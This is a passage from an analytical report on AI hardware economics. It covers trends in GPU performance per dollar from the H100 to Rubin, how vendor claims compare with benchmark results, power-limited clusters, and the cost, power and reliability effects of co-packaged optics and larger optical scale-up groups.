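By the last period, new purchases provide 80% more computing power per dollar than at the start, but the fleet as a whole provides only 21% more. The gap is smaller in the real market because spending has grown so fast. Epoch AI's quarterly figures give an average computing power per dollar of 1.61 on its scale for all chips bought from 2023 to 2025, compared with 2.32 for those bought in the final quarter. Applying the final quarter's figure to all spending over those years would overstate the computing power by 44%.

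Old chips also stay in service longer when computing is scarce, because owners have little reason to scrap chips that earn more than they used to. According to Observer, Kress said that customers renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, even as Rubin was ramping up.

Blackwell's share of spending rose from 20% to 79% in a year, much like the share in the example. If Rubin's share rises the same way, it will reach about 80% in the second half of 2027. Most of Rubin's effect on the average cost of new computing would then come in 2027, even though it shipped in 2026.

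### Whether yearly releases speed up progress

NVIDIA now releases a data-centre generation about once a year instead of every two years or more. It's tempting to conclude that costs will fall faster. But shorter intervals may simply bring smaller improvements. A yearly gain of 1.48 times compounds to about 2.2 times over two years, so these two schedules follow the same trend:

| Year | Gains of 1.48× every year | Gains of 2.2× every two years |
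|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.19 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 2.20 |
| 4 | 4.80 | 4.84 |

Buyers on the yearly schedule still benefit, because the newest chip on sale is six months old on average instead of a year old. Half a year of progress at this rate is a gain of about 22% (1.48^0.5 = 1.22). Buyers get this gain once, when the schedule changes, and growth then continues at the old rate. Putting systems into production a month sooner also gives a one-time gain, of about 3%.

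The trend becomes steeper only if the gain per calendar year rises, and peak performance per dollar shows little sign of that so far. On Epoch AI's scale, the H100 scored 0.80 at its 2023 price, and the GB200 started at 1.72 a little over two years later. That is 2.15 times as high, or a gain of about 42% a year. The GB300 scored 2.33, 35% above the GB200's starting score. If about ten months separated them, the rate was 44% a year.

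Epoch AI has no price for Rubin, but SemiAnalysis' estimates of what each GPU costs to own and run can be used instead. Ibarra and colleagues put the cost per GPU-hour at $1.84 for the GB200, $2.36 for the GB300 and $3.57 for Rubin. Rubin has 3.5 times the GB200's 4-bit speed and costs 1.94 times as much per hour, so each dollar buys 1.8 times as many operations. Over about 21 months, that is an increase of 40% a year.

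These estimates are too rough to detect a small change in how fast costs fall, but they do not support a forecast in which costs fall faster because chips are released more often. They also depend on 4-bit arithmetic. For a developer who still trains in 16 bits, a dollar of Rubin time buys about 18% fewer peak operations than a dollar of GB200 time.

Higher prices could reduce the gain further. NVIDIA has been absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders, and it expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% as Rubin shipments grow. It plans new prices for the financial year that starts in early 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Rubin could therefore become more expensive after launch, unlike the H100.

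### Vendors' claims and benchmark results

Peak speed is a poor guide to how much faster a model will run, so buyers look at benchmarks. The best known is MLPerf, which the industry consortium MLCommons runs. Its training tests measure how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of quality, as MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* explains. Companies run these tests themselves and submit the results, whereas SemiAnalysis runs its InferenceX benchmark itself, on many chips, and repeats it as software changes.

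NVIDIA's claims for Rubin over the previous generation vary widely. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* lists three times the performance per watt, announced at a company conference, and later 67 times the throughput for AI agents. NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* gives a third figure, also for agents, but SemiAnalysis had yet to review that result when IT Brief New Zealand reported it. NVIDIA puts Rubin's lead over the GB300 at 2.5 to 3.7 times in MLPerf's inference tests.

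Much of this range comes from testers comparing the chips at different response speeds. CoreWeave, a cloud company, measured ten times as many tokens per megawatt on Rubin as on the GB200, with each user receiving about 150 tokens a second. Ibarra and colleagues point out that the GB200 figures dated from 2025. They compared CoreWeave's Rubin results with their own July 2026 tests of Blackwell chips, including the GB300. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300 at up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about four times as many at 200. At 300 it produced 5.4 times as many, but only because the GB300 could barely run that fast.

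Rubin's performance per dollar was about 1.5 times the GB200's at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and about three times between 200 and 250. The lower figure is probably the better guide for ordinary services, because Patel and colleagues found that a typical provider of the same model, DeepSeek R1, served each user about 35 tokens a second. The Rubin data came from a pre-production rack, and no one, including SemiAnalysis, had independently checked it.

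Blackwell's measured gain over Hopper exceeded the vendor's claim at a favourable response speed. Huang said in 2024 that Blackwell would be up to 30 times faster than the H100 at inference. Patel and colleagues later measured a gain of up to 55 times for the GB200, at 75 tokens a second per user. Gains per dollar ranged from 9.7 to 65 times depending on the response speed, according to a summary on the SemiWiki forum. None of these multiples is suitable for a general estimate of computing costs, because each applies to one model served in one way.

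Training results are more modest. On 256 GPUs, CoreWeave trained the language model DeepSeek-V3 2.7 times faster with Rubin than with the GB200. With a much smaller model on a single rack, the ratio was 1.9. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports training up to 1.6 times faster on the GB300 than on the GB200. For inference, the results in NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* work out at 28% more tokens per GPU for the GB300 on DeepSeek R1. Dividing each of these gains by the increase in SemiAnalysis' hourly cost gives the work done per dollar:

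| Test, relative to GB200 | Speed per GPU | Cost per hour | Work per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek R1 inference | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.00 |
| GB300, best training result | 1.6 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Rubin, DeepSeek-V3 training | 2.7 | 1.94 | 1.39 |
| Rubin, Llama 3.1 8B training | 1.9 | 1.94 | 0.99 |

On these figures, two of the four comparisons show no saving. Even the best Rubin result is a saving of only about 21% a year since the GB200 shipped. A new generation can be much faster and still barely lower the cost of some jobs.

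Rubin's performance will probably improve, because its software is new. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software changes alone raised the training speed of NVIDIA's existing systems by 20–85%. For inference, NVIDIA says the GB300 reached up to 2.7 times its original DeepSeek R1 throughput within six months. Comparing a new chip with a year-old result for its predecessor attributes these software gains to the hardware. Using the predecessor's latest result is fairer for someone buying today, though it may understate the new chip's eventual performance.

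The number of chips in a test also affects the comparison. In the same MLPerf round, 8,192 GB300s trained DeepSeek-V3 in 1.53 minutes and 1,024 Rubins took 4.14 minutes. Multiplying chips by minutes suggests that each Rubin did almost three times as much work per minute as each GB300, but this overstates Rubin's advantage because very large clusters lose more time to communication.

A fairer comparison is with 8,192 of Google's Ironwood chips, which took 1.70 minutes, 11% longer than the GB300s. Each Ironwood chip cost about $12,000, compared with $43,000 for a GB300, so Google got about three times as much training per dollar spent on chips in this test. Such comparisons aren't always possible, because companies choose which tests to enter. For example, Google submitted nothing to an earlier inference round, as taekim noted in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a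 No-Show Again*.

### When power is the limit

A company can have the money for more chips and no electricity to run them. The computing power that it can operate is then

computing power = the lesser of (budget × performance per dollar) and (available power × performance per watt)

Suppose a company has a site with 100 megawatts of power. For each megawatt, an older system costs $30 million and provides one unit of computing power, while a newer one costs $66 million and provides two units. The newer system's performance per dollar is therefore 9% lower. With $3 billion, the company should buy the older system, which provides 100 units instead of 91. With $6.6 billion, the newer system provides 200 units, while the older one still provides 100 because the site has no more power.

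Dividing each GPU's maximum power by its peak speed gives roughly the energy each operation uses, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

| GPU | Maximum power (watts) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 | 1.28 | – | – |
| H100 | 700 | 0.71 | 0.35 | – |
| GB200 | 1,200 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| GB300 | 1,400 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Vera Rubin | 2,300 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.07 |

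With 16-bit arithmetic, efficiency improved by a factor of 2.2 between the A100 and Rubin, or about 14% a year, but it has declined since the GB200. With 8-bit arithmetic, it has improved by nearly 30% a year since the H100. A developer who moved from 16 bits on the A100 to 4 bits on Rubin would have improved efficiency by about 60% a year, with much of that coming from the smaller number formats.

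The table uses maximum power, but operators may run the chips below it. NVIDIA's site plan allows 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, including cooling and networks, which suggests a setting well under 2,300 watts. A count of operations also leaves out the energy used to move data. Patel and Singh cite figures for older chips, on which fetching 64 bits from external memory took 1,300–2,600 picojoules, hundreds of times as much as a single operation. Measured tokens per megawatt are therefore a better guide for inference.

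Efficiency gains don't necessarily lower costs for buyers. Huang estimated NVIDIA's share of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $20–25 billion for Hopper and about $30 billion for Grace Blackwell, with Rubin higher still, according to VectorShift's summary of a November 2025 earnings call. Customers who are short of power will pay more for a chip that does more with each megawatt. Their compute can grow only as fast as their power supply multiplied by performance per watt, however large their budgets.

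## Estimating the cost and power that optical links save

Chips account for most of a cluster's cost and power use, but the links between them also contribute to both. Most links between racks are optical, carrying data as light through glass fibre. Every optical link needs hardware at each end to convert electrical signals to light and back. A newer design called co-packaged optics (CPO) does this conversion beside the switch chip and uses about a third as much power. Operators have begun to use it in the scale-out network. Optical links inside the scale-up group are a separate case because their main benefit is performance.

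### From the switch chip to the fibre

A switch passes data between many links. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, describe how a signal travels from a conventional switch to the other end of a link. The switch's main chip sends an electrical signal through 15–30 cm of copper to a pluggable transceiver, a removable module in the front panel where the fibre connects. The copper weakens and distorts the signal, so a digital signal processor in the module has to repair it. A modulator then varies a laser's light to match the signal, and the light enters the fibre. At the far end, a second transceiver turns the light back into an electrical signal and repairs it again.

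With CPO, the conversion happens in an optical engine, a small component in the same package as the switch chip. The electrical signal travels only tens of millimetres, so it needs no signal processor, and the chip can send it with simpler circuits that use less power. Designers put the laser outside the package, in a removable module that feeds light to the engine through its own fibre, because lasers fail more often than the other parts and work badly in heat.

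NVIDIA's *Scaling AI Factories with Co-Packaged Optics for Better Power Efficiency* puts the electrical loss at up to 22 decibels with a pluggable transceiver and about 4 with CPO. The share of the signal's power that survives is

share = 10^(−loss ÷ 10)

which gives 0.6% for the pluggable path and 40% for CPO.

A pluggable transceiver that carries 800 gigabits a second (Gb/s) uses about 16–17 watts, including 6–7 for its signal processor. Patel and colleagues estimate that the optical engines and lasers in NVIDIA's first CPO switch use 4–5 watts for the same amount of data. Meta gives similar figures for Bailly, a CPO switch from the chip company Broadcom, with 15 watts for a pluggable transceiver and 5.4 for CPO. In the first comparison, dividing watts by bits per second gives about 21 picojoules per bit for the pluggable transceiver and 6 for CPO.

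Removing the signal processor accounts for a little over half of the difference. Linear pluggable optics keep the removable module but leave out the processor, so they would capture only that part. Few buyers have adopted them.

### The saving for a whole cluster

Patel and colleagues worked out what CPO would save in a cluster of GB300 racks connected by three layers of switches. Networking makes up 15% of the cluster's cost and 9% of its power. Transceivers account for 60% of the network's cost and 45% of its power. With 200,000 GPUs, the cluster would draw 435 megawatts, and the transceivers would use 17 megawatts, or about 4%.

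The study puts CPO in the scale-out network and keeps pluggable transceivers in the smaller front-end network. It also considers a CPO network with only two layers.

| Change from a three-layer pluggable network | CPO, three layers | CPO, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Transceiver power | −84% | −84% |
| Switch power | +23% | −21% |
| Total network power | −23% | −48% |
| Total cluster power | −2% | −4% |
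| Transceiver cost | −86% | −86% |
| Total network cost | −31% | −46% |
| Total cluster cost | −3% | −7% |

Moving the optical engines into the switches cuts transceiver power by 84%. Transceivers use 45% of the network's power, so this removes about 38% of it, but the switches then use more, and the net saving is 23%. Since the network uses only 9% of the cluster's power, the cluster saves 2%. Linear pluggable optics would cut network power by 16%, which is about 1.4% of the cluster's power.

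The 3% cost saving looks too low. If the network is 15% of the cluster's cost and becomes 31% cheaper, the cluster should cost 4.7% less. The two-layer figures are consistent, because 46% of 15% is 6.9%.

The gap may come from how much of the network's cost is switches. CPO raises switch costs by 81% in the three-layer case. If switches made up everything except the transceivers, the network saving would be

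0.86 × 60% − 0.81 × 40% = 19%

and 19% of 15% is 2.9%, which matches the published 3%. To get 31%, switches would have to be only about a quarter of the network's cost, with cables and network cards making up the rest. The percentages alone can't settle which is right, so a forecaster should use 3–5% for a three-layer network.

### How the vendor's margin absorbs the saving

CPO hardware costs less than the transceivers it replaces. Patel and colleagues estimate that a later version of NVIDIA's switch will need 36 optical engines at about $1,000 each, or $36,000 in total. A conventional switch of the same capacity needs 72 generic transceivers, also at about $1,000 each, or $72,000.

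But the buyer gets the optical engines as part of the switch, and the switch vendor adds its own margin. At a gross margin of 60%, the price becomes

$36,000 ÷ (1 − 0.60) = $90,000

The buyer would then pay 25% more for the optics than before. The two options would cost the same at a margin of 50%. At NVIDIA's GPU margin of about 75%, the engines would cost $144,000, twice as much as the transceivers.

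The cluster study still shows a saving because it compares CPO with NVIDIA's own transceivers, which are more expensive than generic ones. If a buyer could get generic transceivers for half the price, a pluggable network that cost $100 million would cost $70 million. The CPO version would cost about $65 million instead of $69 million, because it still uses a few transceivers. The saving would fall from $31 million to about $5 million, which is less than 1% of the cluster's cost. Large buyers who already negotiate hard on transceivers would therefore save little money by switching to CPO, so the case for it depends on power and reliability.

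### Removing a layer of switches

Much of the extra saving in the two-layer case comes from buying fewer switches. If each switch has k ports and the network has L layers, the largest number of GPUs it can connect at full speed is

GPUs = 2 × (k ÷ 2)^L

NVIDIA's first CPO switch, the Quantum-X Q3450, has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s. A network of these switches can connect up to 10,368 GPUs with two layers (2 × 72²) or 746,496 with three. A full two-layer network uses three switch ports per GPU and a three-layer network uses five, so going from three layers to two cuts the number of switch ports by 40%.

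Not all of this saving is due to CPO. NVIDIA's conventional Q3400 switch also has 144 ports, so a buyer could build a two-layer network of the same size with pluggable transceivers. Patel and colleagues describe a two-layer cluster of 18,432 GPUs that uses pluggable transceivers. For such a buyer, the fair comparison is between networks with the same number of layers, and the saving from CPO would be closer to the three-layer figure than to 7%.

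The case for CPO is stronger in larger clusters. NVIDIA's SN6800, a Spectrum-X Ethernet switch, puts four switch packages in one box and has 512 ports of 800 Gb/s. Two layers of these switches could connect 131,072 GPUs, compared with 8,192 for two layers of 128-port switches. The box splits each port's data between its four packages internally. A buyer can do the same with separate switches, but has to install and manage the extra cabling.

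### The saving in months of chip progress

A one-off saving is easier to judge next to the steady improvement in chips. If s is the saving and g is the yearly growth factor in performance per dollar, the same gain from better chips would take

months = 12 × −ln(1 − s) ÷ ln g

The table uses both the 49% measured trend and the more cautious 40%.

| Saving on cluster cost | Extra compute per dollar | Months at 49% a year | Months at 40% a year |
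|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3.1% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 7% | 7.5% | 2.2 | 2.6 |

At the measured trend, CPO is worth about one to two months of ordinary progress, and the buyer gets it only once.

The comparison assumes that the cluster runs equally fast with either kind of optics and that the buyer spends the savings on more of the same equipment. It also applies a trend for chips to the cost of a whole cluster. If chips made up half the cluster's cost and nothing else improved, its performance per dollar would grow by only about 20% a year, and the saving would be worth two to five months. That is probably too pessimistic about the rest of the cluster, because faster chips also increase the computing done with the same buildings and servers.

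### Power claims from vendors

NVIDIA's claims sound much larger than 2–4%. The company first advertised 3.5 times better power efficiency, with 30 watts per connection for a pluggable transceiver and as little as 9 for CPO. It now claims a fivefold improvement for its Ethernet switches, from 25 watts per port to 5. A transceiver that uses 25–30 watts probably carries 1,600 Gb/s. If so, the original 30 and 9 watts are equivalent to 15 and 4.5 watts per 800 Gb/s, in line with the estimates from Patel and colleagues.

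These ratios are plausible, but they apply only to the optics. Transceivers use 4% of the cluster's power, so better optics alone can't save more than that. Going from 3.5 to 5 times better efficiency raises the saving from 71% to 80% of transceiver power, a difference of about a third of one percent of the cluster's power.

A chart from NVIDIA (2025) is easy to misread for the same reason. It is labeled as showing about three times as many GPUs for the same power, but it covers only the power used by the network's optics. A site with a fixed supply of electricity could not run three times as many GPUs.

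Lambda, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, makes a more careful estimate in *Unbox one of NVIDIA's first co-packaged optics switches with us*. It lists 3.95 kilowatts for the co-packaged optics (CPO) switch and 7.0 for a standard one, a saving of 3.05 kilowatts per switch. A cluster of 10,368 GPUs needs 216 switches, so CPO would free 658 kilowatts. Lambda calculates that this could power 470 more GB300 GPUs at their maximum of 1.4 kilowatts each.

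But a GPU can't run without its share of the CPUs, memory and network. Dividing the 435 megawatts in the earlier example by 200,000 GPUs gives 2.175 kilowatts each. With this figure, the number of extra GPUs falls by more than a third.

| GPUs in cluster | Power freed (kW) | Extra GPUs, Lambda's figure | Extra GPUs at 2.175 kW | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 37 | 26 | 17 | 3.0% |
| 4,608 | 305 | 217 | 140 | 3.0% |
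| 10,368 | 658 | 470 | 303 | 2.9% |
| 41,472 | 4,392 | 3,137 | 2,019 | 4.9% |

Even these numbers may be too high. The optics save about 12 watts per port, so 144 ports should save 1.7 kilowatts per switch rather than 3.05. Lambda may have compared the switches' maximum power ratings, which can differ from their actual use. Saving 1.7 kilowatts per switch would free enough power for about 170 more GPUs in the 10,368-GPU cluster, or 1.7%. Lambda also warns that the layout of racks, cooling and power distribution determines how much of the saved power can go to GPUs.

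### Reliability in tests and in use

When a link fails during a training run, many GPUs can sit idle, so better reliability could be worth more than the power savings. NVIDIA first claimed 10 times higher resilience than pluggable transceivers and now claims 15 times. In 2025, Meta presented more detailed evidence from its tests of 15 Broadcom Bailly switches.

Meta saw no failures in the first 4 million port-hours, where one port-hour is a 400 Gb/s port running for an hour. After 15 million port-hours, or about 11 months for 15 switches, Meta estimated that co-packaged optics (CPO) averaged 2.6 million hours between failures. The range for pluggable transceivers was 0.5–1 million hours, with a global figure of 550,000. CPO therefore ran about three to five times as long between failures.

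This result is encouraging but rests on few failures, about six if Meta divided total hours by the number of failures. With so few, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.8 million hours per failure. CPO would then be 2 to 12 times as reliable as transceivers are by the global figure, a range consistent with NVIDIA's original claim but not with the newer one.

Meta's result for Bailly may not apply to NVIDIA's switches. Bailly sends 100 Gb/s on each lane and uses large modulators that tolerate temperature changes. NVIDIA's switches send 200 Gb/s on each lane and use tiny ring-shaped modulators, which Patel and colleagues describe as 10–100 times more sensitive to temperature. They also note that Meta ran its test in a laboratory, and that a working data centre may have larger temperature swings and more trouble with dust.

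Lambda has since deployed NVIDIA's switches in a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs in Quebec. According to Photonics Online's *Lambda Announces World's First Large-Scale CPO Deployment Of NVIDIA Photonics Switches*, the network carried data at the same rate as one with conventional optics, with delays 3.8% shorter within a rack and 10.1% shorter across a larger group of racks. The optics ran at a median of 36°C, compared with 51°C for pluggable ones. Cooler parts usually last longer, but the announcement repeats the "up to 15x" figure without giving failure counts, and the cluster is too new to show how the parts age.

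Lambda estimates that a data centre with 128,000 GPUs needs about 655,000 pluggable transceivers. If each one fails every 550,000 hours on average, about 29 will fail every day. At Meta's CPO failure rate, the same number of devices would have about six failures a day. The value of having fewer failures depends on how much work each one interrupts. If network faults wasted 1% of all GPU-hours, for example, cutting them by four-fifths would add about 0.8% to the cluster's useful output. The 3–7% cost saving does not include this gain.

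### Servicing and supplier lock-in

Data-centre operators like pluggable transceivers because a technician can easily swap a failed module at the front of the switch. With CPO, replacing a damaged fibre connection means opening the switch and threading in a new one without disturbing the others. A failed optical engine could put the whole switch out of use. Meta's study gives an unserviceable failure rate of only 0.06%, but each such failure would take down 64 ports of 800 Gb/s.

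The designs partly address this objection. The Q3450 has 18 laser modules, each serving eight ports. These are the parts most likely to fail, and a technician can still remove and replace them. Its optical engines are on detachable assemblies. NVIDIA solders the engines in place in the Ethernet switches, but each package has 36 engines and needs only 32.

NVIDIA also argues that CPO has fewer parts and gives technicians fewer chances to damage something. This has some support, since 80% of the optical modules that operators return after a link failure turn out to have no fault. The cause is often dirty contacts or poor connections, and a switch fully assembled at the factory has fewer of those. NVIDIA's claim that CPO is "much easier to install and replace" is fair for the cables and lasers, but not for the engines.

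Supplier lock-in is a harder objection to answer. Pluggable transceivers follow common standards, so a buyer can make many suppliers compete. With CPO, the buyer has to take the optics that come with the switch. The earlier margin calculation shows what this could cost. Standard connectors and socketed engines would restore some competition, and an industry group is working on them, but current products are still largely proprietary.

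Some buyers are considering near-packaged optics, a compromise that places the optical engine close to the chip but in a separate package, which makes it easier to replace. EconoTimes' *CPO and NPO Optical-Engine Shipments Projected at 62.9 Million in 2028*, which reports a December 2026 forecast by the market research firm TrendForce, lists Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent among the likely first users. Google is developing its own optical components. In January, Patel and colleagues expected it to avoid CPO for some time because of concerns about reliability.

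### Production in late 2026

TrendForce's *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026) reported in July that NVIDIA had begun shipping its Ethernet CPO switches to selected partners and that Broadcom was shipping Bailly in limited quantities. In August, NVIDIA announced that the Ethernet CPO switches were in full production and named CoreWeave, Lambda, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle as the first adopters. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Compute Architecture Paves the Way for Scale-Up Optical Interconnects* (2026) estimated that CPO would make up only about 0.5% of the optical modules in AI data centres this year.

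TrendForce expects three shortages to limit growth. The first is in optical engines, which few suppliers can make with an acceptable yield (the share of units that work). Yield matters because each switch package needs many engines. If each of the 36 engines in NVIDIA's Ethernet package had a 99% chance of working after assembly, all 36 would work in 70% of packages (0.99^36), although the four spares would make many of the rest usable.

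Factories that make silicon photonics are also short of capacity, and new production lines take a long time to build. Advanced packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one unit, may be the most important limit for a compute forecast because AI chips need it too. NVIDIA's Ethernet switch package measures 110 by 110 mm, more than twice the area of a Blackwell GPU's. While packaging is scarce, making more CPO switches could mean making fewer AI chips.

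Heat and materials add to the difficulty. In 聯合新聞網's *AI運算再快也怕「塞車」 解析破局關鍵CPO共同封裝光學*, a Taiwanese news report, the head of a national semiconductor centre compares the chip to a furnace and says that even small temperature changes shift the wavelength of the light. An industry analyst in the same report warns that Taiwan's laser makers depend on imported indium phosphide wafers, mostly from China, the United States and Japan. NVIDIA has tried to secure its supply by investing $4 billion in the laser makers Lumentum and Coherent.

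In December, TrendForce forecast that shipments of co-packaged and near-packaged engines would reach 62.9 million in 2028, about 18 times as many as in 2027, which implies about 3.5 million in 2027. The forecast depends on manufacturers proving the quality of their production in 2027 and finding a faster way to align the fibres. With today's most careful method, which adjusts each part while light passes through it, the 2028 volume would require about 1,500 alignment machines. A simpler method might need only 12 in ideal conditions.

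For a forecast of total compute, the saving has to be multiplied by the share of new clusters that use CPO. With a share of 0.5% in 2026, the effect on the average cost of a cluster is too small to measure. TrendForce thinks CPO could reach 35% of optical modules by 2030. If clusters using CPO made up the same share of cluster spending, a saving of 3–7% per cluster would lower the average cost by 1–2.5%, or roughly half a percent a year at most.

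## Estimating the performance that optical links add

Optical links between racks lower a cluster's cost by only a few percent. Inside the scale-up group, they could help the same chips do more work by cutting the time they spend waiting for data. Most links there are copper. Patel and colleagues put copper's reach at two metres at most when each lane carries 200 Gb/s, so a group has to fit in one or two racks. Optical links reach hundreds of metres, so the switches become the main limit on the group's size.

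The size of the group matters because a GB300 can send 900 gigabytes a second to other GPUs in the group, but only 100 to GPUs outside it.

### Why group size matters

A large model has to run on several chips because its parameters don't fit in one. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*, calculate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would fill at least 13 H100s with 16-bit parameters alone. Chips that share a layer of the model each do part of the arithmetic, then combine their results before going on. The time for each exchange is roughly

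exchange time = number of rounds × delay per round + data sent ÷ bandwidth

When eight chips process 8,192 tokens of a prompt, each chip must send about 470 megabytes per exchange. This takes at least 0.5 milliseconds at 900 gigabytes a second and 4.7 milliseconds at 100.

When the model generates text for one user, each exchange between chips moves only about 33 kilobytes, so delay matters more than bandwidth. Llama has 126 layers with two exchanges per layer, so the chips must complete 252 exchanges for every token. If a token takes 10–25 milliseconds and communication can use up to a tenth of that, each exchange has to finish within 4–10 microseconds.

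Mixture-of-experts models add another kind of traffic. Their layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them, such as 8 of 256 in DeepSeek-V3. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens must travel to them and back. Xu and colleagues estimate that a chip handling 512 tokens needs 117–235 gigabytes a second to do this in 0.5–1 millisecond, more than the GB300's link outside its group can carry. Spreading the experts over a larger group also leaves each chip with fewer parameters to read from memory.

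Long contexts also need memory, because a model stores intermediate results for every earlier token. *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (Thürmer, Scotto di Perto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a 5-trillion-parameter model that stores about a megabyte per token, or 5.2 terabytes for a single user with a context of 5 million tokens. A rack of 72 GPUs with 288 gigabytes each has 20.7 terabytes, enough for the model and three such users. However, the other model in the study needs only about a twentieth as much memory per token, so better model design can also reduce the need for larger groups of GPUs.

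### Gains from linking 72 GPUs instead of 8

NVIDIA's move from 8 linked GPUs to 72 is the best-measured precedent, although these groups use copper links. SemiAnalysis ran the first two tests in the table. LMSYS ran the third, which tested the open-source serving software SGLang, and NVIDIA submitted the last result to MLPerf.

| Test | Gain per GPU | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, GB200 rack against B200 servers | Up to 4.4× | Best response speed only |
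| Kimi K2.5, GB200 rack against one B200 server | 3.1× | Way of dividing the work |
| DeepSeek V3/R1, GB200 rack against H100s | 3.8× for prompts, 4.8× for output | Newer chip and smaller number formats |
| Llama 3.1 405B, GB200 rack against a B200 server | Nearly 1.5× | Way of dividing the work |

The first test is the closest to a like-for-like comparison. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* (2026) reports that the rack's cost advantage peaked at 3.87 times, when each user received 125 tokens a second. The rack could spread the model's experts over up to 32 GPUs, and the B200 system over up to eight. SemiAnalysis' February tests had found almost no advantage at 130 tokens a second. The tests used different software setups, so a forecaster shouldn't treat either result as a fixed property of the hardware.

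The Kimi result is harder to attribute to group size. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on Kimi K2.5* reports that the rack produced 12,587 tokens a second per GPU, compared with 4,021 for the server. But the rack did best when only eight GPUs generated the output, the same number that an ordinary server has.

Much of the gain in LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) came from the newer chip. With larger number formats, the rack's lead over the H100 falls to about 2.7 times for prompts and 3.3 times for output. The GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth. Dividing out these chip improvements leaves a gain of perhaps 10% for prompts and a third for output, which reflects the combined effect of the larger group of chips, better software and larger memory.

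Llama 3.1 may have gained less because it has no experts to spread across GPUs. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Blackwell Ultra sets reasoning records in MLPerf debut* attributes much of the model's improvement to using separate GPUs for processing prompts and generating output.

These tests don't show that going from 72 GPUs to several hundred would bring another gain of the same size. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) compared one group of 256 GPUs with eight groups of 32, all generating text with DeepSeek-R1. In one setting with 2,048-token contexts, the small groups matched the large one. In another, the large group did better even with a third of the bandwidth.

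### Simulations of larger optical groups

Estimates for larger groups come from simulations, often by companies that develop optical hardware. All the gains below are simulated.

| Study and task | Baseline | Optical system | Gain in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernadskiy and colleagues: training on 32,768 GPUs | Groups of 144 | Groups of 512, 2.2× bandwidth | 1.6–2.7× |
| Madhavan and colleagues: 128,000-token prompts on 288 GPUs | Groups of 72 | One group, 4× bandwidth | 2.9× |
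| Madhavan and colleagues: million-token prompts on 1,152 GPUs | Groups of 72 | One group, 4× bandwidth | 2.3× |
| Thürmer and colleagues: text generation on 512 accelerators | Electronic switches | Optical circuit switches | Up to 1.65× |

*Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues, 2025) comes from Lightmatter, which makes the optical technology modelled in the paper. The two systems it compares differ in both group size and bandwidth. When both had groups of 512, the optical one trained only 1.3–1.4 times faster. For the model with the most experts, group size therefore accounts for a factor of about two (2.7 ÷ 1.3). For the model with the fewest, it accounts for only about 14%. The comparison also suits the optical system unusually well, because a full set of experts occupies 512 GPUs (32 sets of 16), which exactly fills one optical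 group.

*Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, Carson and colleagues, 2026) models how quickly GB300-class GPUs process prompts. Three of its four authors also worked on the Lightmatter study. The modeled times for a batch of 64 prompts of 128,000 tokens each show why a large speedup may not lower costs much. The last column multiplies the total time by the number of GPUs.

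| System | Computing (s) | Communicating (s) | Total (s) | GPU-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 GPUs, copper | 56.1 | 20.3 | 76.4 | 5,500 |
| 288 GPUs, copper within racks | 14.3 | 35.5 | 49.8 | 14,300 |
| 288 GPUs, optical group | 14.3 | 2.3 | 16.6 | 4,800 |

The optical group is three times as fast as the 288 GPUs in separate copper groups. But an operator who cares mainly about cost would run the job on one copper rack. The optical group is 4.6 times as fast as that rack but does only about 15% more work per GPU, so the gain matters most to customers who will pay for a fast answer.

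Gains were also small when arithmetic was the main limit. For million-token prompts on 72 GPUs, optics saved only about 4%. The study also simulated a service in which groups of eight GPUs handled incoming prompts. Higher bandwidth shortened the longest waits for a first token by 12–20% but raised total throughput by only 1–4%.

Thürmer and colleagues found a similar pattern in text generation. With one user, their 5-trillion-parameter model produced 698 tokens a second on the optical network and 458 on the electronic one. With 16 users, the time saved by the optical network fell from 34% of each step to 7%, because the chips spent much longer reading stored context. Providers usually serve many users at once to keep costs down, so the lower figure may be more relevant to the price of inference. Adding accelerators didn't always speed up responses. With contexts of 64,000 tokens and up to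 four users, response speed peaked at 64 accelerators on the electronic network and 128 on the optical one.

The energy savings in the same study look more impressive, with up to 119% more tokens per unit of energy. Even in systems of 8 and 16 accelerators, where speed barely changed, energy efficiency rose by 35–37%. That part of the gain depends on the power assumed for each kind of switch.

Real optical systems may perform worse than these models predict. Madhavan and colleagues leave out cost, heat limits and any extra delay in the optical links. *Cross-Layer Analysis of Thermal Tuning Stalls in Wafer-Scale Optical Interconnects* (2026) points out that earlier studies largely assume steady conditions. When temperature changes disturb ring-shaped modulators, the network can stall while the modulators readjust.

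### Optical groups already in use

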